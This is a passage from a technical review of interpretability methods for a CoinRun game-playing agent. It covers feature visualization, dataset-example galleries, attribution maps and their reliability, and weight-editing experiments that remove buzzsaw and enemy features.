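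In Seaquest, a submarine game, the images for first-layer neurons resembled edge detectors. Results from deeper layers varied. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one of three Rainbow neurons appeared to capture the lanes. The image for one output neuron of the Seaquest Rainbow agent suggested the submarine and the seabed, while the images for DQN's outputs were not interpretable. Some Pong images contained small objects that looked a little like balls, but Such and colleagues said these resemblances needed further investigation. They had also tuned some of the regularization by hand to get better images.

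It isn't clear why this study got some readable images from deeper layers when the CoinRun team got none. Atari games also have a small, fixed set of graphics, so agents should be able to use pixel shortcuts there too.

The same software included a tool that searches recorded play for the image patches that activate a filter most strongly. These patches confirmed that one neuron in the third convolutional layer of a Seaquest agent detected the submarine. They also helped explain some of the puzzling synthetic images. For one Rainbow neuron, the top patches showed the submarine approaching the surface of the water. Another filter always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, perhaps giving later layers a fixed reference point.

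### Patches from real observations

Hilton and colleagues used dataset examples. For each of the 16 NMF directions based on activations, they found the observations and positions with the strongest activation and cut out the patch of the screen at each position. They limited the number of patches from any one position so that a single spot could not fill the gallery. Then they looked at the patches and labeled each direction by hand.

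The table groups their 16 labels by type.

| Type | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls, platforms and steps | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; left end of platform (two directions); right end of platform (two directions); step |
| Boxes | Left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Coins and hazards | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle |
| Edges of the screen | Top or right edge of screen |
| More than one reading | Velocity squares or left edge of screen; buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right; left end of platform or bottom or right of screen (with a question mark) |

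The method worked far better than gradient ascent, since most directions have a label a player would understand. About half the labels describe the shape of the terrain, which makes sense for a game about jumping.

Two directions share the label "left end of platform" and two share "right end of platform". The labels don't show how the directions in each pair differ. They may respond to different kinds of platform, or to different pixels of the same kind. None of the 16 labels mentions lava, although lava kills the character. The network may recognize a chasm from the platform ends on either side of it, or its lava detector may have been too weak or too rarely active to be among the 16.

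Four directions have labels that join different things with "or". In some cases, the patches may share something that people overlook, such as a few pixels common to a buzzsaw and a platform. In others, the direction may detect two unrelated things in different parts of the screen.

### One example for every position

The second possibility is a particular concern in CoinRun because the character and the velocity squares always appear in the same places on the screen, whereas a dog can appear almost anywhere in a photograph. A gallery of the strongest patches could easily miss something else that a feature detects only in one corner.

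Hilton and colleagues therefore made a spatially aware version. For each position on the screen, they found the observation that activated the feature most strongly there and put its patch at the same position in a new picture. They limited how often they could reuse an observation. The resulting mosaic has the same layout as the game screen, and its patches are transparent where even the strongest activation is weak.

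The mosaic for the coin feature shows coins on the right half and is mostly transparent on the left, because coins never appear there. The top left corner, however, shows white squares, because the feature also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the character is running right at full speed.

The label "coin" is therefore incomplete, because activity in this feature indicates a coin in one part of the screen and moving right at full speed in another. The network's dense layers have separate weights for each position, so they can use the two signals differently, and sharing a channel may let a layer with only 32 channels represent more. But someone who adds up the feature's attribution over the whole screen could easily mistake the total for the effect of coins.

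### What the strongest examples leave out

Even a gallery for every position shows only the patches with the most extreme activations. Hilton later pointed out that all the patches for the study's "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature contain buzzsaws, but in the interactive display the feature is often active on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

For example, suppose a platform adds 4 to a feature's activation and a buzzsaw adds 1. A platform alone scores 4, and the two together score 5. The strongest examples will then all contain a buzzsaw, even though the feature mainly detects platforms.

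Research on image classifiers suggests that this is a common problem. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of a photograph classifier one at a time and measured how much each image's classification changed. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most strongly, out of 50,000, accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, which would be hard to guess from its top examples.

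Looking only at top examples also favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" describes all three of those pictures, but so does "animal", so both labels get a perfect score. A better measure divides the number of pictures where the unit is active and the label applies by the number where at least one of these is true:

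$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{active} \cap \text{labelled}|}{|\text{active} \cup \text{labelled}|}$$

"Pet" then scores 3/3 and "animal" scores 3/6. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones, and only five reliably gave the altered labels a lower score.

CoinRun suits such a measure because the game program tracks the position of every object. A researcher could count how often the coin feature is active when no coin is present and how often it is inactive when one is. Hilton and colleagues published no such count for their 16 labels, which they based on inspection.

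A feature's label also depends on which images are examined. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in a language model. Different collections of text suggested different concepts for the same neuron, and each concept looked convincing by itself. The CoinRun examples all come from the play of a skilled agent, so they include few failures and no levels with the coin in an unusual place. The labels describe what the features respond to in ordinary play and could be wrong elsewhere.

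### Would synthetic images have been better?

Experiments with people suggest that the failure of gradient ascent was not a serious loss. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel in GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster with real photographs. However, the new photographs were chosen from the extremes of activation, so the experiment didn't test whether people understood the middle of the range.

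In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthetic images reveal causes better. They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People scored 68% with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with real photographs or other alternatives, and 60% with no references. Neither kind of image helped much, and the synthetic ones had no clear advantage.

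Synthetic images can also be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image still being generated. This let them make the synthetic images show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. They also found that, through the first two thirds of an unaltered network's layers, a synthetic image for a class such as "cat" produced activations no more like those of real cats than pictures of unrelated things did.

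Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be predicted from a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no method of predicting its activation on other inputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between those two values. The theorem concerns synthetic images, but the reasoning also gives grounds for caution about dataset examples, which are the inputs with the highest activations in a sample. The researchers advised using synthetic images for exploration, not for confirming a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods such as real examples.

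More recent techniques produce clearer pictures. *VITAL* (2025) steered the optimization towards the statistics of real images, and participants in two user studies found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But clearer pictures aren't necessarily more faithful. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints can introduce biases. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model of human brain responses. In a region known for responding to faces, the most face-like image did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing from several runs by eye, which makes the result depend partly on what the researcher expects to see.

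### Learning to generate realistic frames

A learned generator is a middle option between free optimization and real examples. Such and colleagues had suggested using one for Atari, and Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) built one in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They had tried ordinary gradient ascent on an Atari agent with blurring, random shifts, rotation, rescaling and cropping, but the resulting images looked nothing like the game.

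Their generator is a variant of a variational autoencoder. One network compresses each frame into a short code, and a second rebuilds the frame from the code. The team trained both on 10,000 frames of gameplay, then ran gradient ascent on the code instead of the pixels, so every step produced an image resembling a game screen.

An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose small details that can be crucial to play, such as the ball in Pong, which covers only a few pixels. Rupprecht and colleagues gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's output, and also penalized rebuilt frames that changed that output. They tested this by having agents play using only rebuilt frames. The Pong agent averaged 14 points on real frames, −8 on frames from an ordinary autoencoder and 14 on frames from their version. The improvement was smaller in Q*bert, where the three scores were 64, 26 and 31.

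The team mostly used the generator to find situations that produced particular outputs, not to label hidden features. In Seaquest, they looked for frames where the agent gave a high value to each action. For every action, many of these frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, even though the only sensible action then is to go up. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and test games confirmed that it usually died by suffocation.

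They found a similar flaw in a simulated driver that had trained only among careful pedestrians. The situations it rated worst included other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. When the team tested it among distracted pedestrians, it ran them over.

In both cases, the images suggested a hypothesis and new test runs confirmed it. The test runs matter because the images also reflect what the generator has learned about how the game looks. *Feature Visualization* had already pointed out that, with learned constraints, it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

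### A simulator for an agent with memory

A single frame is also not enough to explain an agent with memory, because its behaviour depends on what happened earlier. A team that included Lee Sharkey extended the idea to whole sequences of CoinRun play. Sharkey presented the project in slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. Explaining sequences is difficult partly because an agent's actions affect what it sees next through the game program. Gradients can't flow through that program, so a researcher can't use them to trace an activation back to an earlier action.

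The team trained a neural network to imitate the game and connected it to the agent, whose weights stayed fixed. This let gradients flow back through both the agent and the simulated game. The team could then search for sequences in which the value estimate was high, low, rising or falling, in which the agent took particular actions, or in which one neuron in the agent's memory activated strongly.

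The write-up, *Saliency as causality*, is an unfinished draft with placeholders for many figures and results. According to the draft, most single neurons in the memory were hard to interpret even with realistic sequences. Directions that combined many neurons looked more meaningful. The team found these directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the combinations that vary most. In Hilton's agent, by contrast, the NMF directions were close to single channels. It's hard to say why the results differ, because the agents have different architectures and the teams examined different kinds of layer.

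One experiment tested the labels by changing the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the direction labelled "buzzsaw", the team moved it in the direction labelled "box" instead. Boxes are safe to land on, but buzzsaws are deadly. After the swap, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, as expected if the labels were correct. This is evidence of how a direction affects behaviour, which images of what activates it can't provide.

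But the draft has only a note to add statistics where the results should be, so a reader can't tell how large the effect was or whether the swap made the agent play worse in other ways. In a second swap, the team replaced the direction for "chasm with an island" with the one for "chasm". The draft reports that the agent then jumped to its death more often, as if it expected to land on an island, but that explanation would make more sense if the team had made the opposite replacement. The simulator was also imperfect. The team had to remove the game's backgrounds, and some sequences continued after the character had reached the coin.

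## What do the attribution maps show when the agent errs, and how far can they be trusted?

The agent failed about 1 in 200 levels. Hilton and colleagues used their interface to step through some of these failures and could usually work out the cause. They published three cases, which they described as cherry-picked. They didn't report how often each kind of mistake occurs, so we can't tell which kinds are most common.

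### Three failed levels

In the first case, the character is in mid-air when a moving enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw. While the buzzsaw is out of sight, the agent steers too far to the right. The buzzsaw then reappears, too late for the agent to avoid it.

In the second case, the agent presses down while the character is standing on a box. Hilton and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to delay a jump, but pressing down when the character is on a box makes it step off, and here it steps onto an enemy.

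The third failure happens during a jump towards a lower platform. The picture stays centred on the character, so objects below can drop out of view as the character rises. Once the agent can't see the platform, it doesn't move far enough right to land on it.

The first and third failures both depend on the network's lack of memory. A human player would remember a buzzsaw or a platform that had just gone out of view.

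Bad luck in the random sampling of actions often contributes too. Suppose a level has five moments when one particular action would be fatal, and the policy gives that action a probability of 0.1% each time. The agent survives all five with probability 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 99.5%, so even a nearly perfect policy would fail about 1 such level in 200 through bad luck alone. The interface shows the sampled action next to the network's outputs, so a researcher can distinguish an unlucky sample from a bad policy.

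The maps probably contributed less to these three explanations than the frames did. Anyone who knows the controls and that the network has no memory could reach much the same conclusions by watching the video slowly. A map of the value estimate also can't show that the agent pressed down to delay a jump. A direct test of the first explanation would be to paint the buzzsaw back into the frames where the enemy covers it and see whether the policy steers away, but Hilton and colleagues reported no test of this kind.

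### Searching for surprising steps

Failures are easy to find because the level ends without a coin. To find less obvious errors, the team searched for steps that turned out much better or worse than the value function predicted. They measured this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for training agents. It adds up the one-step advantages $\delta_t$ described earlier, giving less weight to those further ahead:

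$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first term remains, so the result varies little but relies heavily on an accurate value function. At 1, the sum equals the discounted reward the agent actually received minus the original estimate $V(s_t)$. Errors in later value estimates cancel out, but the result is affected by all the luck in the rest of the level. Hilton and colleagues kept their training settings of $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so a surprise 13 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one.

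For example, suppose the value jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 for one frame and then falls back. Ignoring the slight discount, the one-step advantage is +0.03 on the way up and −0.03 on the way down. GAE for the frame before the jump is 0.03 − 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0015, because the two nearly cancel. For the frame with the high value, it is −0.03, so the search picks out the frame where the estimate was wrong. An unexpected death lowers GAE over many earlier frames. If the value stays at 0.90 until the character dies, GAE is −0.90 at the last step and still about −0.45 thirteen steps earlier.

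An extreme result can mean that the value function was wrong, the agent sampled an unlucky action, or something unpredictable happened in the game, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. The search can also miss steady errors. If the estimated value were 5 percentage points too high in every frame, the excess would cancel out of each difference until the level ended.

### Two false detections

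The team found a couple of cases, which they called hallucinations, where the network seemed to detect an object that wasn't there. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The network had apparently mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

In the other example, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the map showed a larger negative attribution around the character.

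Both mistakes fit the team's view that the network recognizes objects from small configurations of pixels. If so, it could mistake a background shape with the right colours for a coin, even though a person would not.

Neither error changed what the agent did, which the team says is because both were too brief. The value estimate doesn't choose actions, but the policy uses the same layer of features, so a longer false detection of a buzzsaw might have made the agent swerve or jump.

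The maps were more useful here than in the three failures. A sudden change in the value could have come from anywhere on the screen, and the map attributed it to one feature in one place. If the map is right, repainting the background behind the crouching character should return the value to about 94%. But the study didn't report this test either, and two examples don't show how often such errors happen.

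### Attributions with unexpected signs

In the published example, ten spots hold more than 80% of the attribution. This makes the map easy to read, but it also means that one misleading spot can change the whole explanation.

The attribution maps look misleading in some spots. Coins usually have positive attribution and enemies negative, as you would expect, but in the same example the buzzsaw feature has positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it.

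The team's best guess is that this comes from collinearity, meaning that two signals nearly always occur together. Their example is coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A network could learn to add 1 point for each, or to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

| What is visible | Network A (coin +1, wall +1) | Network B (coin +3, wall −1) |
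|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

If training includes only the situations in the first two rows, both networks make identical predictions, so training doesn't move either network's weights towards the other's. Any two weights that add up to 2 would work equally well.

Integrated gradients would correctly reflect the weights of both networks. The map for network B would therefore show the wall as bad news, even though seeing the wall means that the coin is near. A surprising sign may thus accurately describe an arbitrary feature of the network rather than be an attribution error. In that case, we can't conclude from "bad news" that the network treats the object as a danger.

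The same reasoning could explain the buzzsaw. If one buzzsaw always activates the feature at two neighbouring positions, the network can reach the same total by subtracting 1 point for each, or by subtracting 3 for one and adding 1 for the other. Hilton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A negative sign can also arise when the network uses one input to cancel a disturbance in another. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which one input is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. The best way to recover the signal is to calculate $x_1 - x_2$, which gives $x_2$ a weight of −1 even though it contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

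In CoinRun, a coin detector might also respond to yellowish backgrounds. If it reads 5 when the coin accounts for 3 and the background for 2, the network could subtract the output of a background detector. The background would then have negative attribution only because it corrects the coin reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that many popular attribution methods give importance to such corrective features, called suppressors. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the same problem in causal terms and argues that feature importance can't be measured properly without knowing how the features and the target influence one another.

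Correlated features create a general problem for attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states in its subtitle that no feature ranking is "faithful, stable, and complete" when features are collinear. In the toy case, a faithful ranking must differ between networks A and B, even though they play identically. Training several agents from different random starting weights would show which signs are consistent and which vary between training runs.

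Another option is to attribute to groups of correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends this, and proves that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group. In the toy case, the coin and wall together get +2 in both networks. But the combined score doesn't show whether the network depends on the coin or the wall, which matters when the two appear separately.

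### Unusual frames

The maps are strangest when an unusual event makes the network produce extreme values. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative attribution. Such frames also tend to have a large residual, the part of the attribution outside the named features. This is a problem because researchers looking for errors most want to understand unusual frames.

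Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the mixed signs, though features may be interacting in more complicated ways than usual. They suggest the residual arises because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so rare frames have little influence on the directions it finds. Large values count for more in the squared error, but probably not enough to change this, since one frame with attributions ten times the usual size would contribute only about 5% of the total in a sample of 2,000. The sample may also contain no frames like the one in question.

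Integrated gradients can also go wrong when small disturbances spread through a network. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests attribution methods on networks that analyse molecules, using cases where the right answer is known. In some of these networks, a tiny disturbance at an atom outside the relevant pattern passes through the layers to the output. The resulting spike in the gradient makes integrated gradients give an unfaithful explanation. Something similar might happen in CoinRun's outlier frames, especially with only ten points along the integration path, but the CoinRun study provides no evidence either way.

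### Earlier maps of game-playing agents

Researchers had been making similar maps for Atari agents for several years. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's outputs changed. They called the result saliency. For the policy, the saliency at position $(i, j)$ is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I_{ij}) \rVert^2,$$

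where $z$ is the list of action scores, $I$ is the original frame and $I_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur around that position. If the blur changes one score by 2 and another by 1, the saliency is ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5. They calculated a similar map for the value estimate.

This method measures the effect of removing information, so it needs no path or baseline. But squaring the change removes its sign, so the value map doesn't show whether the information raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. The method also works on regions of pixels, whereas the CoinRun maps identify a particular feature.

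Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents with a known flaw. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's preferred action, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but in all three games tested, the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. The researchers also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students. The share who correctly chose the agent trained without useful hints as the more robust one was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

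This is good evidence that a map can expose a crude shortcut in a known place. But *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) notes that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps, and that they had planted the shortcut themselves. Their other findings were interpretations of maps from ordinary agents. For example, when a Breakout agent's value map highlighted one end of the brick wall as the agent tunnelled through it, they concluded that the agent had learned the value of tunnelling.

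In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how reliable such interpretations are. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

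The claim that a character in CoinRun was mistaken for a buzzsaw can be tested, because it can mean that a specific direction in layer 2b became active at the character's position and lowered the value function's output by a specific amount. A researcher can measure both the activation and its effect on the output.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own with a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state.

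- **Breakout tunnels.** If the agent aims at tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves. The team shifted the bricks sideways, and in some tests moved the ball and paddle as well. The saliency around the tunnel changed with its location.
- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The team reset the score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned different amounts of reward, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.04 to 0.27.
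- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies close to the player appeared to be more salient. Measurements showed no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

The third result is particularly relevant to tools like the CoinRun interface because the researchers had formed the mistaken impression by watching the maps. A person who steps through hundreds of frames can easily see a pattern that isn't there.

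Another reading of the Breakout result is that the agent, trained on one fixed layout, may have learned something about one part of the wall. In that case, the map was right and the general claim about tunnels was wrong. Atrey and colleagues assume that an agent that understands tunnels would treat them alike wherever they are. CoinRun levels vary, so its agent has seen objects in many arrangements, and moving one should disturb the network less. CoinRun is therefore better suited to this kind of test, provided the level generator could have produced the new arrangement.

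### Comparing with a randomized network

A convincing attribution map may reflect the picture more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, from the output layer down. A map that explains what the network learned should then change completely. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible in the map even after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The ranking of the attributions by size also stayed similar, but their signs lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

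In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. The integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the input, and an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

Because the attribution method uses a zero baseline, it gives no attribution to an input of zero, whatever the gradients are. In the CoinRun maps, the inputs are the activations of layer 2b. If someone randomized all the layers above 2b, the coin feature would still be active mainly on coins, and any attribution it received would appear there. A coloured spot on a coin therefore shows that layer 2b detects coins, but is weak evidence that the value estimate uses them.

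The signs and relative sizes are better evidence, since they depend on the upper layers. Random weights would not tend to make coins positive and buzzsaws negative. The odd signs described above are therefore a problem, because they affect the most informative part of the map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomization test's results depend on the task and the data. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed. CoinRun screens also contain several objects, so the maps may be more reliable there than on photographs with one central object.

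*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every interpretability method needs a comparison of this kind. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights in all or some layers, or on partly trained networks. For the CoinRun agent, the natural comparison would keep the layers up to 2b and randomize the rest, but Hilton and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

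### What an attribution can predict

Even if a map reflects what the network learned, it may not help a researcher answer their question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people who use methods like integrated gradients to predict how an output would respond to a change in one feature can do no better than random guessing, unless they know more about the network.

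The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The problem appears even with a single activation $a$. The table describes three functions that are 0 at $a = 0$ and 1 at $a = 3$, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in every case.

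| Shape of the function | Attribution at $a = 3$ | Effect of a slight increase in $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at $a = 1$, then stays level | 1 | None |
| Rises to 2 at $a = 2$, then falls by 1 per unit | 1 | Output falls |
| Stays at 0 until $a = 2$, then rises by 1 per unit | 1 | Output rises |

The attribution measures the total change since the baseline, but the effect of a further increase depends on the slope at the endpoint, so a positive attribution for a coin doesn't imply that a stronger coin signal would raise the value further. A plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of a slight increase in all three cases.

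The artificial baseline makes this worse because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, training doesn't constrain the gradients on unfamiliar parts of the path. Two networks could therefore produce the same output for every real frame and still have different attributions.

The theorem describes the worst case over a large class of possible networks, so it doesn't prove that attributions are misleading for any particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients was close to random guessing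 on both questions. On the image datasets, all the other methods they tested, including gradients, were also close to random guessing.

These image experiments treated single pixels as features, and layer 2b's object detectors should be easier to interpret. The theorem also concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, whereas CoinRun researchers often want to know what would happen if a feature disappeared completely. Attributions don't generally answer that question either when features overlap or interact. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the network many times with the relevant change. This takes very little compute for a network this small.

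Researchers must also choose which output to explain. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticize maps that explain an agent's exact actions. A car that moves left by 0.12 and one that moves left by 0.15 may both avoid a collision, so the features that explain the difference don't matter to the driver's success. The researchers instead look for the parts of a frame that the agent needs to earn the same reward. The CoinRun value maps also concern reward, but only the network's prediction of it.

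### Using maps to choose experiments

Saliency maps can still be useful despite these criticisms. Atrey and colleagues concluded that they are good for exploration, meaning that they can suggest hypotheses to test with experiments. For example, Greydanus and colleagues had a Ms. Pac-Man agent that played badly, and its maps showed that it wasn't tracking the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had little direct incentive to avoid them. The maps didn't prove that this was why the agent failed to track the ghosts.

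Many later studies have stopped at the first stage. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers still use saliency maps for agents mainly as an exploratory tool, and tries to make the analysis more systematic by measuring how the maps change during training. In a small CoinRun project, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pandev compared heat maps from five kinds of agent and interpreted them as showing what the agents attended to. One agent's maps increasingly highlighted platform edges and collectibles. Pandev took this as a sign of better perception, but did not move or remove those objects to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

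Hilton and colleagues were more cautious, writing that attributions may require some care to interpret and listing the maps' strange behaviour among their questions for further research. They also tested two features directly. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a hypothesis as a chain from what is salient, to what the agent has learned, to how it behaves. For the CoinRun agent, one such chain would be that buzzsaws have strong negative attribution, the network detects them with one direction in layer 2b, and the agent uses this direction to avoid them. If so, an agent that can no longer use that direction should hit more buzzsaws but otherwise play as well as before. Hilton and colleagues tested this prediction by editing the network's weights.

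## Did editing the network confirm the features?

Hilton and colleagues edited the trained weights so that the layers above 2b no longer received a chosen feature. They made one version of the network without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left. Each version played 10,000 levels with no further training.

Both edited agents received ordinary observations. The team altered the observations in only one test, in which the unedited agent played with invisible buzzsaws. That test measured how often an agent dies when it can't see buzzsaws, so the team could compare the edit's effect with that rate.

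### Removing a direction from the weights

Let $v$ be the feature's NMF direction. At any position on the screen, we can split the 32 activations $a$ into a part that points along $v$ and a part at right angles to it. The edit keeps only the part at right angles:

$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v, \qquad P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Mathematicians call $P$ an orthogonal projection. For example, take two channels and the direction $v = (3, 1)$, so that $\lVert v\rVert^2 = 10$ and

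$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activation (6, 2) is exactly twice $v$, so the projection turns it into (0, 0). The activation (0, 5) only partly overlaps with $v$, and the projection subtracts half of $v$, or (1.5, 0.5), from it, leaving (−1.5, 4.5). The projection therefore also changes signals that only share a channel with the feature, and it can produce negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs.

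The team built the projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a. That layer's kernel has 5×5 positions, and at each position a 32×32 matrix $K$ connects the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. Because $P$ is symmetric, projecting the activations first gives the same result as changing the matrix:

$$(Pa)^{\mathsf T} K = a^{\mathsf T}(PK)$$

Replacing $K$ with $PK$ at all 25 positions completes the edit. In the two-channel example, an outgoing channel with weights (2, 1) would normally receive 14 from the activation (6, 2) and 5 from (0, 5). The edit changes its weights to (−0.1, 0.3), so it receives 0 and 1.5 instead.

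A pooling layer lies between 2b and 3a, so strictly the edit removes the direction from the pooled activations. This makes little difference, because L2 pooling acts on each channel separately. If every activation in a window is a multiple of $v$, the pooled result is also a multiple of $v$, and the projection removes it.

The real directions had nearly all their weight on a single channel, so the edit was nearly the same as deleting one input channel, which sets about 800 weights to zero (25 positions times 32 outgoing channels), or 0.2% of the network. The disturbance in the (0, 5) example would therefore have been much smaller in practice. The network has no residual connections, so the deleted signal cannot bypass layer 3a.

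Zero is a sensible value for a deleted channel. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, found that setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation. In CoinRun, the upper layers also normally receive zero from a buzzsaw channel wherever there is no buzzsaw. But in training they would rarely have received that zero together with all the other signals that a buzzsaw produces.

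### The results

The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by the object that the character hit.

| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
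| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths on buzzsaws about 34 times as common, and removing the left-moving enemy feature made deaths by those enemies about 29 times as common. Chance can't explain either increase, since the 12.76% death rate, measured over 10,000 levels, has a standard error of only about a third of a percentage point.

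Both edits removed one direction from the same layer, but the buzzsaw edit left deaths by left-moving enemies at 0.16%, and the enemy edit left deaths on buzzsaws almost unchanged. If the agent played worse only because deleting any channel damages a small network, each edit would have raised both kinds of death.

A stricter control would delete something of the same size but unrelated to the feature. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for a vision model, using disturbances that match the deleted signal in size and position but not content. Hilton and colleagues published no such control, but it probably would not have changed the conclusion, because the effects were so large and specific.

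### How blind was the agent?

A death rate of 12.76% is hard to interpret on its own, because even an agent that can't see buzzsaws survives most levels. Some levels have few buzzsaws or none, and the character will sometimes jump over one by luck. With invisible buzzsaws, the original agent died on them in 32.20% of levels. Taking that as complete blindness and the original 0.37% as full sight, the edited agent had gone

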